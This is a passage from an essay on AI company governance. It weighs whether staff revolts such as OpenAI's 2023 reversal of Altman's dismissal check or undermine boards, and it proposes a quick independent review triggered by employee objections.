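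The trust has elected directors, but it is not known to have removed one, and its directors are not known to have stopped a release against management's wishes. Amodei announced the training delay of November 2026 himself. This may mean the trust and the managers have agreed so far, or the trust influences them in private.

Anthropic's staff might be more willing to accept a cautious decision than OpenAI's were in 2023, because many of Anthropic's senior researchers publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. That willingness would protect a board more if it slowed a dangerous project than if it dismissed a popular founder.

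### Staff as a check on the board

The board could also be wrong in a dispute with staff. If directors whom nobody can vote out make a terrible decision, or make a good one and refuse to explain it, employees may be the only people who can stop them in time. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman's dismissal reversed in five days, whereas Delaware's attorney general took more than a year to review the company's restructuring.

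Employees also know things that part-time directors don't. When nearly every employee thinks a decision will wreck the company, the directors should take that seriously as evidence. And employees are free to quit, so a board that can't persuade people to work for it can't solve that problem with more legal power.

This is a good argument for making boards explain themselves, but a weaker one for letting staff decide the outcome. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but only its employees signed the letter. They also had money at stake and hadn't seen the main evidence against Altman. And staff threats to leave are an unreliable check on a board's mistakes, because they work only when a rich company wants to hire the staff.

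A fairer arrangement would let staff trigger a quick independent review. If, say, a third of them signed an objection to a dismissal, the board would have to show its evidence to a retired judge or similar outsider, who would report within two weeks. Signatories would agree not to resign before the report. WilmerHale's review took months, so the board would need to have its evidence ready to allow a much faster one. The dismissed executive could use the two weeks to organise, though staff who expected a credible answer soon would have less reason to follow him.

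### Could a mass threat support a cautious board?

A mass threat to resign could also help a cautious board. If the Safety and Security Committee stopped a release and OpenAI's managers looked for a way around it, several hundred researchers could threaten to leave unless the company obeyed. Managers would only have to follow a decision that the committee had the authority to make, and it would be easy to check whether they had. The committee's support would also give the researchers some of the protection that Altman and Murati gave the signatories in 2023.

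If the board dismissed a chief executive, employees might help it more by promising to stay than by threatening to leave. The directors need enough people to keep the work going under a successor, as in the second row of the table, but not most of the company. If a few hundred employees had publicly promised to remain in 2023, the directors could have kept the company running, and it would have been safer for others to wait.

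Even the 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may be reluctant to make such promises. That was a request to the government, which their own chief scientist also signed. Opposing their managers would be much riskier, and the October dismissals have probably increased the risk. Money could also deter them. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Altman was leaning towards postponing OpenAI's stock market debut until 2027. A board that provoked a crisis shortly before the debut would threaten employees' wealth, as the 2023 board did when it put their share sale in doubt.

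The Foundation could make such support easier to organise by publishing the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, along with the 2024 board resolution that defines its powers. Both are still secret. Until employees can read these documents, they can't easily tell whether managers have defied the committee, and they are unlikely to risk their jobs over a breach they can't identify.
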